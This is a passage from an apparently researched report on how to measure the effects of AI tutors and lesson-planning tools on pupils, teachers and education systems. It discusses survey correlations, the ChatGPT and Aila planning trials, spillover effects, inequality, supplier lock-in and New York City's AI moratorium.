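Conversation logs avoid some of these problems because they record what pupils did. But a pupil who sends the tutor 60 messages in an evening may be collecting answers, doing extra practice or finding the work hard. In the census, 56% of AI users who had trouble focusing on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of other AI users. An assessor could mistake heavy use for the cause of poor concentration when it is actually a result.

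The same difficulty affects far larger surveys. The OECD asked 15-year-olds about chatbots in the 2025 round of PISA, its international school test, which covered 760,000 students according to *What AI is doing to how children learn* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that those who used AI once or twice a week performed much like those who didn't use it. Daily users had lower science scores, but *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (El Mostrador, 2026) adds that the OECD warned against reading this as cause and effect. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether daily use lowers scores or struggling students are more likely to use chatbots daily.

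How often a pupil requests an answer without attempting the problem is more informative than her total use of the AI tutor. An assessor can calculate this rate and check whether it falls as she gets to know a topic. A diligent pupil should need less help with the same kind of exercise by the end of term. The school can also switch the tutor off on a few randomly chosen days and see who still does the homework.

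Logs from the school's tutor record only what pupils do in that tutor. In the schoolwork survey, 44% of the teens who used AI for school had found a tool blocked on a school network or device, and 59% of those had switched to their own. Lesson observation is also incomplete. ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) describes research by Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving in which some students felt pressure to hide their AI use, and others deliberately held back their best work for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. A teacher who notices duller essays might conclude that pupils are losing the ability to write, when some of them are holding back on purpose.

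### Asking a machine what you wouldn't ask a person

The psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished instrumental help-seeking, in which a learner asks for just enough help to do the task herself, from executive help-seeking, in which she gets someone else to do it. A count of questions includes both kinds, such as "Why do you flip the second fraction?" and "What's number 7?", but an assessor should welcome an increase only in instrumental help-seeking.

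Learners in Google DeepMind's workshops felt comfortable asking an AI questions, which could help a pupil who never raises her hand. But if she stops asking people, teachers lose information they need. Beck Tench, who co-founded the Harvard centre, told ABC News that teachers "can't see their students anymore", partly because students now take their questions to chatbots. This account is based on interviews and a survey of teachers and principals, without a count of the questions students asked.

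Transcripts cannot settle the matter. Here are invented weekly figures for one quiet pupil:

| | Questions to the tutor | To the teacher | To classmates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutor | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The tutor adds help | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| The tutor replaces people | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| The tutor gives her the confidence to ask people | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The supplier's dashboard would show six questions in each of the last three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to randomly assign whole classes to use the tutor or not, and count how many questions pupils in both groups ask people, before and after the tutor is introduced. Assigning whole classes matters because a teacher who gets fewer questions from one pupil may spend the time with another. Researchers should also identify the quiet pupils beforehand and analyse them separately, because an average could hide a large change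 among four children in a class of 30.

Many classroom questions are about which page to turn to, so a drop in questions to the teacher would not prove harm. A more direct test of Tench's concern is to ask teachers to predict which pupils will get which topics wrong on the next test. If teachers with the AI tutor predict less accurately than those without it, they have lost some knowledge of what their pupils misunderstand. If they predict just as well, perhaps because they read the tutor's summaries, the lost questions may not matter much for teaching. They could still matter for safeguarding, because a child who asks about homework sometimes goes on to mention a welfare problem.

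Time with classmates has received even less attention. Most of the tools in the causal studies that Fesler and colleagues reviewed were one-to-one chatbots, and none of the studies examined the use of AI in the social side of learning. To measure time with classmates, an observer can note every 30 seconds whether a chosen pupil is talking to a teacher, a classmate or nobody. The observer should also record what the talk is about. The first few visits should not count, because pupils behave differently with a visitor in the room.

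### Attachment and loneliness

A pupil can use an AI tutor every day without being attached to it, but some children report something closer to attachment to chatbots in general. Among the AI users in the census, 25% of those who had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. But when asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. Among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% chose a chatbot.

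More frequent users were also lonelier. Fifty-four per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of ten among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) reports a similar association. Lonely children may look for company in a chatbot, using the chatbot may keep them from finding company elsewhere, or something else, such as moving to a new school, may cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Common Sense Media says its survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

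It would be unethical to assign lonely children to a chatbot companion as an experiment, but researchers could randomise how a school's AI tutor responds when a pupil mentions a personal problem. One version might offer a sympathetic sentence and the name of a member of staff, and the other might also offer to pass on a message. Researchers would then measure how many pupils talk to an adult. There is plenty of room for improvement, since only 39% of the children who had discussed feelings with AI said a chatbot had ever told them where to get mental health support.

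### Changes too slow for a short trial

Very little of this evidence can show cause and effect. Only three of the 20 causal papers in the March 2026 review measured any social or emotional outcome, and the reviewers call the effects on children's emotional and social development largely unexamined. The experiments by Liu and colleagues do show cause and effect, but in adults, after a few minutes of AI use. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day or build up with daily use.

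A short trial would probably miss a slow change even if it measured the right thing. Suppose a tutor lowers persistence by 0.02 standard deviations for each month of use. After six weeks the fall is 0.03, and a trial would need about 17,000 pupils per group for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. After three school years of ten months each, the fall is 0.60, and 44 pupils per group would be enough if the trial assigned them individually. But in three years some pupils will move away, the supplier will replace the model several times, and most of the control group will have started using chatbots themselves.

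Age differences make extrapolation even riskier. An adult who skips a fractions problem has had decades to learn to persist, while a nine-year-old is still learning. The same tutor could therefore affect the child more, or she might adapt to it better than an adult would.

Repeated surveys can show how individual children change only if they follow the same children. Common Sense Media plans to recruit new groups in later years, which will show whether ten-year-olds in 2028 differ from those in 2026, but not whether children who rely on AI at ten give up more easily at 13. To find that out, a school district would have to survey and test the same pupils every year, preferably starting with a group in which it had randomly assigned access to the tutor.

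## Measuring effects on teachers' work

An AI tutor changes the teacher's week as well as the pupil's. A maths teacher may have less homework to mark on Thursday evening, but a list of flagged conversations to read instead. An assessor should look at five things separately:

- time, from diaries kept by teachers with and without the tool
- quality of work, from lessons or feedback that experienced teachers score without knowing who used AI
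- autonomy, from anonymous questions about who decides when to use the tool, and what happens to a teacher who doesn't
- skill, from what teachers can do without the tool
- hidden work, such as checking outputs, supervising pupils' use and fixing faults, from observation and from asking other staff, including the IT technician.

Time has the best evidence, though it comes from tools that help teachers plan lessons, not from AI tutors.

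### Two trials of lesson planning

The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated two randomised trials in English schools. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which science teachers used the chatbot to prepare lessons. The later trial tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of free teaching resources. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic, Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, and the teacher refines the plan. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) published that trial's results in October 2026.

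| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Teachers | 259 in 68 secondary schools | 464 in 108 primary schools |
| Lessons covered | Science in Years 7 and 8 | All subjects in Years 3 to 6 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | Any AI except Aila |
| Weekly preparation, comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Weekly preparation, group with the tool | 56.2 minutes (69%) | 2 hours 30 minutes (76%) |
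| Average saving | 25 minutes | 49 minutes |

EEF gives both results its "high" security rating. But teachers used both tools less as the ten weeks went on, so a school can't assume it would save 32 hours a year (49 minutes a week for 39 school weeks). NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation* gives two main reasons for low use of ChatGPT: many lessons already had materials, and the free version at the time, GPT-3.5, could not make images. The second reason is out of date, but the first also applied to Aila. Aila mainly plans lessons from scratch, and EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* reports that teachers did not always need to do this.

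Teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week. In *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?*, Hills and Henkel (2026) attribute the entire time saving to those lessons. For a primary teacher who gives 25 lessons a week, that is fewer than two lessons, and Aila would have to save 28 minutes on each. The comparison group spent an average of only eight minutes preparing a lesson, so Hills and Henkel can be right only if teachers kept Aila for lessons that take much longer than usual to prepare, such as the first one on an unfamiliar topic. This is plausible, because teachers found Aila particularly useful for unfamiliar topics. However, the main analysis compared total time, so some of the difference between the groups may come from other changes in how teachers worked, or from how they filled in their diaries.

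### What a time diary records

Roy, Aston and colleagues describe the diary in the ChatGPT trial's study plan, which has the same title as the final report. Before learning which group they were in, teachers reported how long they had spent preparing Year 7 and 8 science lessons in their last full week. Then, each week, they recorded how long they had spent preparing the lessons they taught that week. They counted preparation done in the evenings and at weekends, but not teaching, marking or administration. If they planned a lesson in the Easter holidays, they recorded that time in the week they taught it.

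The main result covers weeks six to ten, after teachers had five weeks to learn to use ChatGPT. The researchers assigned whole schools to each group because science teachers often plan together and might have passed AI-made materials to colleagues in the other group.

Gaps in a diary can bias the result. The plan allowed the researchers to replace a maximum of two missing weeks in each block of five with the teacher's average for the other weeks. Suppose a teacher enters 60, 70 and 65 minutes, then has two weeks of 120 minutes each but is too busy to fill in the diary. The researchers would record a total of 325 minutes instead of 435. If this happens equally often in both groups, it has little effect on the comparison.

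Teachers also knew which group they were in. Those trying out a time-saving tool may underestimate how long planning took, and those told to avoid AI may resent the restriction and overestimate. A school can check its own diaries by asking a few teachers to use a timer on two or three evenings.

Even so, a diary with a comparison group is far better than asking teachers how much time a tool has saved them, because teachers don't have to imagine the week they would have had without it. When Oak launched Aila, Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* reported a saving of about three and a half hours a week, based on research with around 60 teachers. The comparison group in the later trial spent less time than that on all their planning. Oak's early users may have had more planning to do, but that probably doesn't explain a saving four times as large as the trial's.

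### Were the lessons as good?

A teacher can save time by preparing worse lessons. To check for this, the ChatGPT researchers planned to collect teachers' materials and choose 40 lessons at random, 20 from each group. Five experienced science teachers would judge them without knowing which group they came from. Each judge would score 16 lessons, so every lesson would have two scores. A lesson could earn up to five marks for each of four qualities:

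- clarity
- how well the activities engaged pupils and checked their understanding
- suitability for the class
- scientific accuracy.

The judges would then meet to rank the lessons from 1 to 40, and the researchers would compare the two groups' ranks.

They found no evidence of a difference. But a study with 20 lessons per group has the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random lesson from the worse group would rank below one from the better group about three times in four. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, add that fewer teachers than hoped sent in materials, and that teachers probably chose the ones they were happiest with. The result is therefore good evidence against a large drop in quality but weak evidence against a modest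 one.

In the Aila trial, independent teachers rated the Aila group's resources no worse than the comparison group's. But resources are only part of a lesson. A teacher who hasn't thought about why question four is on the worksheet may not know what to do when half the class gets it wrong.

A trial in English colleges, due to start in February 2027, will use some lesson observations as well as diaries and materials. EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend* describes the trial as a test of short guidance on using Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guidance and is also running the evaluation, so it has a greater stake in the result than NFER had in the result for Aila.

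### A comparison group with other AI tools

The ChatGPT trial compared teachers who used the chatbot with teachers who used no generative AI. In the Aila trial, both groups could use other AI tools. The 69% and 76% therefore come from different comparisons, and the lower figure does not show that ChatGPT saves more time than Aila.

Suppose a week's planning takes 240 minutes without AI, but teachers in the comparison group already used ChatGPT and took 199 minutes. If the Aila group took 150 minutes, Aila saved 49 minutes compared with what teachers already did, and the Aila group saved 90 minutes compared with using no AI. The 49-minute figure matters more to a school whose staff already use chatbots. A school where nobody uses AI might save more than 49 minutes, though its teachers may also be less willing to try Aila.

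The trial does not show that Aila is better than other AI tools. Some of the comparison group may have used no AI, and encouragement to use Aila may have increased teachers' use of AI in general. Many teachers in the trial preferred other tools. To find out which tool saves more time, researchers would have to assign one group of teachers to Aila and another to a tool such as ChatGPT.

The researchers also asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. But Aila retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection when it drafts a plan, according to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*. The Aila group could therefore benefit from Oak lessons that the comparison group had been asked not to look for. Some of the 49-minute saving may come from those lessons rather than from the AI, so teachers who already download Oak's lessons might save less.

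### Work that the tool creates

The planning diaries should include the time teachers spent checking and adapting AI drafts, since this is part of preparing a lesson. This work can be substantial. Only about half of the ChatGPT group found it easy to review what the chatbot produced, and many Aila users had to adapt its output before using it in class.

With an AI tutor, much of the extra work comes after the planning, so a planning diary would miss it. Here is an invented week for one teacher:

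| Task | Change in minutes |
|---|---|
| Marking homework | −60 |
| Reading flagged conversations | +20 |
| Working out whether homework is the pupil's own | +15 |
| Passwords and laptops | +10 |
| Matching the tutor's exercises to lessons | +10 |
| Total | −5 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a saving of an hour, but if the IT technician also spends half an hour a week on the AI tutor, the school as a whole loses time. An assessor should therefore ask everyone who works with it to keep a diary for a couple of weeks, and to do so again later in the year, because setting up accounts takes the most time in September.

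Supervision can take even longer. In the Eedi trial described earlier, human tutors read all 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. At 15 seconds per message, that is about 15 hours of reading for a trial with 165 pupils. The tutors would otherwise have written messages themselves, so reading the drafts may still have saved them time. For a classroom teacher who was not tutoring anyone before, all of the reading would be extra work.

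AI creates some extra work for teachers whether or not their school buys an AI tutor. In a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 teachers, reported by Kenney, most secondary school teachers thought they had marked work written by AI. Many teachers also said their school had given them no training in AI. Before a school introduces a tutor, it should measure how long teachers spend on homework they suspect was written by AI, so that it doesn't later attribute all of that time to the tutor.

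### AI that advises a human tutor

AI can also help a teacher during a conversation with a pupil. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a 2024 trial of Tutor CoPilot, which showed human tutors three possible replies during online maths chats. The tutor could choose one, edit it or ask for new ones. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 primary-age pupils to tutors with or without this help.

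Pupils whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot were four percentage points more likely to master the topic. Among pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors, the gain was up to nine points. Tutors with the tool were 10 points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. The researchers think this better teaching probably caused the gain.

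This is encouraging, but mastery of a topic is a narrow outcome, and the largest subgroup gain tends to be partly luck. The trial also used models from 2024. Newer models may suggest better replies, but tutors may then get used to accepting whatever appears first.

The limited later evidence points in a similar direction. Fesler and colleagues concluded that regular automated feedback to human tutors can improve both their teaching and pupils' results, with particular promise for less experienced tutors. In the Eedi trial, pupils did at least as well with LearnLM's supervised messages as with a human tutor alone. Langreo (2026) reports in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that the human tutor's level of involvement seems to be a key factor. But most of the recent growth in research has been in AI for students. The AI Hub for Education found that studies of tools for educators had grown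 more slowly.

### Do new teachers still learn the craft?

New teachers seem to gain the most from these tools. In the Aila trial, teachers benefited most if they were new to the profession, less confident in their subject or teaching knowledge, or confident with technology. Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026) reports that newer teachers were more likely than experienced ones to create lesson plans with Aila. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, told Hills and Henkel that planning from scratch is especially time-consuming for new teachers.

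These teachers also have the most to learn from planning. Many of them learn to teach a topic by deciding which example to show first and guessing what pupils will misunderstand. EEF warns that a tool that takes over the whole task could affect professional expertise, but neither planning trial tested what teachers could do without AI afterwards.

New and less confident teachers may also find it harder to notice mistakes. Poet and Aston say that checking AI output could be a bigger task for teachers who are less sure of their subject. Yet in their trial, such teachers saved more time. ChatGPT may have helped them more, or they may have checked less, and a time diary can't show which. A tool's reputation for reliability could also lead teachers to check less. Oak National Academy quotes one teacher who had "faith" in Aila because it draws on Oak's existing materials.

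A school can directly test how well teachers check AI-made worksheets by giving them ten, telling them that some contain errors, and recording how many errors they find and how long they take. This would show whether teachers can find errors, but not whether they look for them in their normal work, when they may be tired.

New teachers may learn from good suggestions. A tutor who sees Tutor CoPilot recommend "How did you get that?" fifty times may start asking it unprompted. The trial can't show whether this happened, because it measured gains while tutors had the tool. Feedback after a session is a more promising way to teach tutors, since they have to run the next session without live suggestions.

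To find out whether a tool builds or weakens skill, a group of schools could randomly give half of their new teachers access to it for a year. All the new teachers would then plan a lesson and respond to pupils' mistakes without AI, and experienced teachers would score the results without knowing who had had access. With 30 teachers in each group, the study would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 teachers per group. No single school could run a study that large, but a large teacher-training provider might.

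Experienced teachers could lose skills too, but they are probably at less risk because they tend to adapt plans they already have. Comparing AI only with careful planning from scratch would be unfair, because an exhausted new teacher without AI may download somebody else's slides and learn no more from that than from using AI.

### Does the saved time reach pupils?

A planning tool can help pupils by improving their lessons or by giving their teacher time for something else that benefits them. Roy and colleagues considered using pupils' science scores as the main outcome, and calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. But only about a third of a standardised test would cover topics taught during the trial, which would dilute that effect to about 0.07. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 1,270 schools, so they measured teachers'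 time and materials instead.

The trial therefore provides no direct evidence that pupils learned more. Teachers said they typically spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, or used it to work less. Some used it for marking or administration. More time for marking might help pupils if it leads to better feedback, but more time for administration probably won't.

The amount of time also limits how much pupils could gain. Forty-nine minutes a week is about 1.6 minutes for each pupil in a class of 30, or 16 minutes each for the three who need the most help. But much planning happens in the evening, when a teacher can't sit down with a pupil. An AI tutor could free time during the lesson, which is more useful for helping pupils. While pupils practise on laptops for half an hour, the teacher could spend ten minutes with each of three pupils, or the whole time dealing with forgotten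 passwords. An observer can record how the teacher spends this time and compare it with lessons where pupils practise on paper.

More rest for teachers also counts as a benefit, even if pupils' scores don't change. Almost all teachers in the Aila trial said planning was a source of stress. Poet and Aston note that workload affects whether teachers stay in the profession.

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both the hopeful and the worried view. In the YouGov poll, half of teachers reported a lighter workload and a third reported shorter hours, so at least one in six felt a lighter workload without working less. Perhaps their days were less frantic, or new tasks filled the time. BETT, an education technology show with an interest in good news about AI, commissioned the poll.

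When the Aila trial ended in 2025, fewer than one in five teachers felt that the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning. The ChatGPT group had been more enthusiastic, as three-quarters thought the chatbot had improved their planning and 78% intended to keep using it. But the published ratings come from only 68 of the 129 teachers assigned to use ChatGPT, and those who liked it may have been more willing to answer.

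### The right to refuse

In both planning trials, use of the tool was close to voluntary. The schools had signed up, and the researchers encouraged teachers to use the tool but let them decide how much. EEF suggests that AI planning tools are most useful when teachers have this flexibility. A school that makes a tool compulsory may not see the same saving.

Suppose a teacher gives 25 lessons a week and saves a total of 49 minutes by using Aila to plan two of them. If the head then requires Aila for every lesson, and it adds three minutes to each of the other 23 because the teacher already has good plans for them, those lessons take an extra 69 minutes to plan. The teacher would then spend 20 minutes more on planning each week than with no AI.

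Neither trial measured whether teachers can keep refusing to use a tool once their school has paid for it. A rule in the staff handbook that lets them refuse is not enough, since refusing becomes much harder if the school stops buying textbooks, reduces planning time because "the AI does it", or sets all homework through the AI tutor. An assessor can ask teachers anonymously whether they could stop using the tool next week, what they would use instead, and whether anyone would hold it against them. For an AI tutor, the assessor should also check whether a teacher can change the exercises it sets or switch it off for one class.

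This freedom has limits. A teacher who opts out of an effective AI tutor also makes that choice for her pupils, whereas opting out of a planning tool mostly affects her own work. If good trials show that the tutor helps, the school could reasonably expect her to offer an alternative that works about as well. It should not demand this if the tutor hasn't yet been shown to help.

Voluntary use also gives the school useful information. When teachers gradually stop using an optional tool, as they did in both planning trials, the school can ask them why. If everyone has to log in every week, usage will be high, but the school will learn very little from it.

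## Measuring effects on the education system

An AI tutor's effect on the education system is more than the sum of its effects on individual pupils and teachers, because pupils compete for the same university places, schools recruit from the same pool of teachers, and employers judge everyone's grades on the same scale. A tutor that does well in a trial with a few dozen schools may have quite different effects once most schools use it.

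### When everybody has the tutor

Imagine 1,000 applicants for 500 university places, which go to those with the highest scores. Half the applicants, chosen at random, get a tutor that raises their scores by 0.20 standard deviations. About 54% of them win a place, compared with 46% of the others, so in a trial, the tutor would appear to improve an applicant's chances by eight percentage points. If all 1,000 applicants then get the tutor, their chances go back to 50%, because there are still only 500 places.

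They would still know more maths, and that benefit doesn't shrink when others learn too. But an assessor should be wary of adding up benefits that depend on beating somebody else.

In symbols, let Y(a, s) be the average outcome for pupils whose own access is a (1 with the tutor, 0 without) when a share s of all pupils have it. A trial in which a share p have the tutor measures the first difference below, while a government deciding on a national rollout needs the second:

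$$\text{trial} = Y(1,p) - Y(0,p) \qquad \text{rollout} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$$

For the university places, these are 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

Researchers can measure such spillovers by varying the share of people who get help. Bruno Crépon and colleagues did this in a 2013 study of job counselling for young graduates in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of jobseekers to help, from none to all, and then chose the individuals at random. Those offered counselling found stable work sooner, but partly by reducing the chances of jobseekers who weren't offered it. A government could vary the share of schools with an AI tutor from area to area in the same way, though it would need many areas.

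### Grades and cheating

AI use can make grades less informative, even for pupils who never use it. Say 30 pupils in a year group of 100 can write a top-grade essay alone. If 28 of the other 70 hand in top-grade essays written by a chatbot, 58 pupils get the top grade, and a university choosing among them by grade alone has a 52% chance of picking someone who earned it. The 30 capable pupils also lose out, because their grade no longer distinguishes them from the 28 who used a chatbot. Comparing AI users with non-users in the same school would miss this loss, because it falls on the comparison group.

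Cheating is hard to count because pupils have good reason to hide it and a teacher's suspicion isn't proof. In one old survey method, each pupil tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she says truthfully whether she has handed in AI-written work this term, and if it lands tails, she says yes regardless. If 70% say yes, the estimated share who cheated is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 40%, but nobody can tell whether a particular pupil who said yes had cheated. With 1,000 pupils, the margin of error is about six percentage points, twice that of a direct question, but the answers are probably more honest.

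Exam boards could test whether grades have lost meaning by comparing pupils' coursework marks with their marks in supervised exams in the same subject. If the correlation fell from 0.7 to 0.4, coursework marks would account for 16% of the variation in exam marks instead of 49%. A new exam syllabus or the after-effects of the pandemic could also weaken the link, so it would help to compare the results with those from subjects in which pupils do their coursework under supervision.

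How authorities respond to AI also affects pupils. The head of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has said that written coursework will face "far more scrutiny" in reformed qualifications (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). If exams replace coursework, pupils who do their best work on long projects will lose out, including those whose schools kept AI out of coursework.

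### How equal gains can widen a gap

A tutor can increase inequality even if it works equally well for everyone who uses it. Here it adds 0.20 standard deviations for each user, but more pupils use it in richer schools:

| | Richer schools | Poorer schools |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for each user | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of pupils who use it | 60% | 20% |
| Average gain | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Nobody does worse, but the gap between the schools widens by 0.08, for example from 0.50 to 0.58. An ordinary trial could easily miss this, because researchers often give every school the same training and support. Take-up might then be 60% in both groups, and researchers would correctly find equal gains, but the gains in the poorer schools would disappear when the support ended. Assessors should therefore record take-up by family income under everyday conditions, and whether pupils have a laptop and a quiet place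 to work at home.

The British government hopes to narrow the gap by aiming AI tutoring at disadvantaged pupils. Schools in England will be able to use the tools by the end of 2027, according to its *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, published in January 2026. The 450,000 are pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, roughly aged 13 to 16, whom the tools could reach each year, though many of them may hardly use a tutor.

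The announcement says one-to-one tutoring can speed up learning by about five months. But as Chantler-Hicks, in *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, points out, this estimate comes from studies of human tutors. In 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5, a "strong pass", in both English and maths GCSE, compared with 52.8% of other pupils. If we treat results as a single bell curve and assume that other pupils gain nothing, different average gains would change these figures roughly as follows:

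| Average gain for disadvantaged pupils | Share with strong passes | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 27 points |
| 0.04 (one in five uses the tutor and gains 0.20) | 26.9% | 26 points |
| 0.20 (everyone uses it and gains 0.20) | 32.4% | 20 points |
| 0.40 (everyone gains about five months) | 39.9% | 13 points |

Even in the last row, where AI matches human tutors and every pupil takes part, the gap narrows by only about half. The government also expects the tools to push the most able pupils further. If better-off pupils use the tools more, the gap could grow.

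### Money, staff and shortages

Schools buy software with money they could spend on staff. The EEF's latest AI trials are free for schools to join. This helps recruitment, but it means nobody can observe what a school would give up to buy the tool.

Suppose a school of 1,000 pupils buys an AI tutor with an average effect of 0.08. To help pay for it, the head doesn't replace a teaching assistant who had been tutoring the 40 pupils who most needed help, raising their scores by 0.30 each. The average gain across the school is still 0.08 − (40 × 0.30) / 1,000, or about 0.07, but those 40 pupils' scores fall by a net 0.22.

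The British government says AI tutoring will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it, but Chantler-Hicks notes that it is unclear how much human teachers and tutors will be involved. AI could replace teachers without anyone being dismissed. For example, a school that has twice failed to recruit a physics teacher might give the class an AI tutor and a supervisor. That could be better for those pupils than a series of supply teachers, but it could also reduce the pressure to fill the vacancy.

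England collects annual data on school staff, vacancies and spending. Analysts could link these records to the date each school started using an AI tutor and see whether staffing changed afterwards. They would need several years of data from before that date. A school may buy an AI tutor because it can't recruit teachers, so a later fall in teacher numbers could be a continuation of the recruitment problem.

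### What suppliers gain

A supplier gains power over schools as it becomes harder for them to switch. After three years, an AI tutor may hold all the pupils' practice records, and teachers will have planned lessons around its exercises. The supplier can then raise its price or change the model, knowing that few schools will leave. Trials usually miss this because they end before the first contract renewal.

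A ministry can track the largest supplier's share of schools, the price at renewal, and the hours needed to switch to a competitor. Market share also affects how many pupils an error reaches. If schools use 20 AI tutors equally and one explains negative numbers badly, about one pupil in 20 gets the bad explanation. If 80% of schools use tutors built on the same model, most pupils in the country could get it in the same week.

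Suppliers also help produce the evidence about their own products. According to Government Technology's *Edtech companies invited to develop AI tutoring tools*, each successful bidder for England's AI tutoring programme would receive £300,000 and would report on impact at the end of the pilot phase. Dawson College's *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* lists Pearson with Anthropic, and Google with Eedi, among the companies funded. An independent check seems necessary, since a government-funded pilot that examined suppliers' evidence found most of their claims about products "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

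The government announced an ed tech certification scheme in November. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that the government will run the scheme itself and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. Certification could save thousands of schools from each checking the same product. It could also strengthen the biggest suppliers if smaller companies can't afford the paperwork, so the government should count how many small companies drop out.

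### What to use when a trial won't do

A staggered rollout is the closest substitute for an ordinary trial. A government that plans to give 60 districts an AI tutor could choose the order by lottery and start 20 districts each year. In the first year, it can compare the 20 districts that have the tutor with the 40 still waiting. Because all the schools in a district start together, the comparison includes much of the effect that neighbouring schools have on each other, such as through competition for teachers. It still misses national effects, such as changes to exams.

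Where nobody has drawn lots, researchers can compare how much districts change:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with tool}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without}}$$

If average marks rise from 60 to 63 in districts with an AI tutor and from 58 to 60 in those without, the estimated effect is 3 − 2 = 1 mark. This method, known as difference-in-differences, works only if average marks in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tutor. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether marks in the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

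Comparing districts can mislead researchers when the districts start using the tutor at different times. If the tutor adds one mark in its first year and another in its second, a district in its second year and a district just starting will both improve by one mark. Comparing the two would make the tutor seem to have no effect. Researchers should compare new starters only with districts that haven't started yet, which becomes impossible once every district has the tutor.

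Measuring slow effects requires records that run for many years, such as exam results, university entry and earnings. Schools already collect much of this, so researchers can follow pupils long after a trial would have lost track of them. The data will be far more useful if schools record now which pupils used which AI tutor, and when, because nobody will be able to reconstruct this years later.

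An assessor can write scenarios for changes that haven't happened yet. For example, a district might pay £15 a year for each of 20,000 pupils, or £300,000 in total. If the supplier tripled its price, the extra £600,000 would pay for ten teachers at £60,000 each, including pensions and tax. This scenario gives the district a good reason to negotiate a price cap before it signs the contract, even though nobody knows how likely such an increase is.

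### New York's year without AI

In September 2026, New York City began a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, when they are about 13. The policy, announced in the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), looks like a huge experiment. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of those in the city's public schools. Teachers may still use AI for planning, and there are exceptions for some pupils, including those with disabilities who need assistive technology.

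Five AI programs remain available as pilots for at most 50,000 high school students, in up to five classes per school. Students may use one of them, the maths coach Edia, for no more than 20 minutes a week. A coalition of students, parents, educators and others will assess the moratorium and the pilots. The coalition will report in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

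The younger pupils are hard to compare with anyone because New York City's moratorium started in every elementary and middle school at once. High school students are too old to serve as a control group, and AI is restricted for most of them anyway. Los Angeles, the second-largest district in the country, is blocking generative AI on student devices in all grades, according to the Associated Press' *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026). Klein (2026) places New York's policy within a growing national movement to restrict AI in schools, so fewer districts remain for comparison.

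Other districts in New York State are a better comparison, since their pupils take the same state tests and are under the same state ban on phones in school. But New York City also introduced limits on screen time in September. If its scores rose faster than those of Buffalo or Yonkers, nobody could say how much of the improvement came from removing AI and how much from less time on laptops.

Having many pupils doesn't solve this problem. If a fifth of New York City's pupils used AI at school last year and it changed their scores by 0.05 standard deviations, removing it would change the city's average by only 0.01 standard deviations. With 600,000 pupils, sampling error would be tiny, but New York is still only one city, and its average could easily drift that far from its neighbours' for unrelated reasons.

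The city also lacks a good baseline. Officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). The moratorium will not show what childhood without AI is like, because pupils can still use chatbots at home.

The best opportunity is probably to compare schools within the city. Officials are switching off AI features in 38 programs, and *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026) lists Amira, a reading program, among the products affected. If licence records show which schools used Amira heavily last year, researchers could compare changes in reading scores at those schools with changes at similar schools that didn't use it. The comparison would be imperfect because schools that relied on Amira may have used screens more in general and so been more affected by the new limits.

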